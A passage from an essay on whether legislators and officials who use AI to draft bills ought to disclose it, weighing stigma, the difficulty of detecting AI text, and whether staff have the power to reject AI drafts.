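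The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure creates stigma, leading legislators to reject good texts or hide their use of AI. Ramiro Rosário believed that disclosure would have defeated his water-meter bill, and he may have been right. But if the information would have changed his colleagues' votes, they had a strong claim to receive it, even if some would have used it badly. Alberta's assembly passed the Whisky Act after disclosure. The only visible stigma in the two debates was a joke, although a voluntary whisky label is an easy case.

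The stigma of disclosing AI use would probably be weaker if every bill had to state whether AI was used, because members who admitted using it would stand out less. Some people would still lie, since no reliable test can show whether AI wrote a short legal text, and a forgotten phrase such as "Claude responded" would rarely give them away. Members of the European Parliament currently break no rule by staying silent about AI use, but a false statement would break one.

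Even a complete disclosure gives people the knowledge they need to refuse, but not the power to do it. A member of parliament can vote against the bill or demand another review, but a junior lawyer in a ministry needs a written right to reject an AI draft and start again, and enough time before the deadline to do so.
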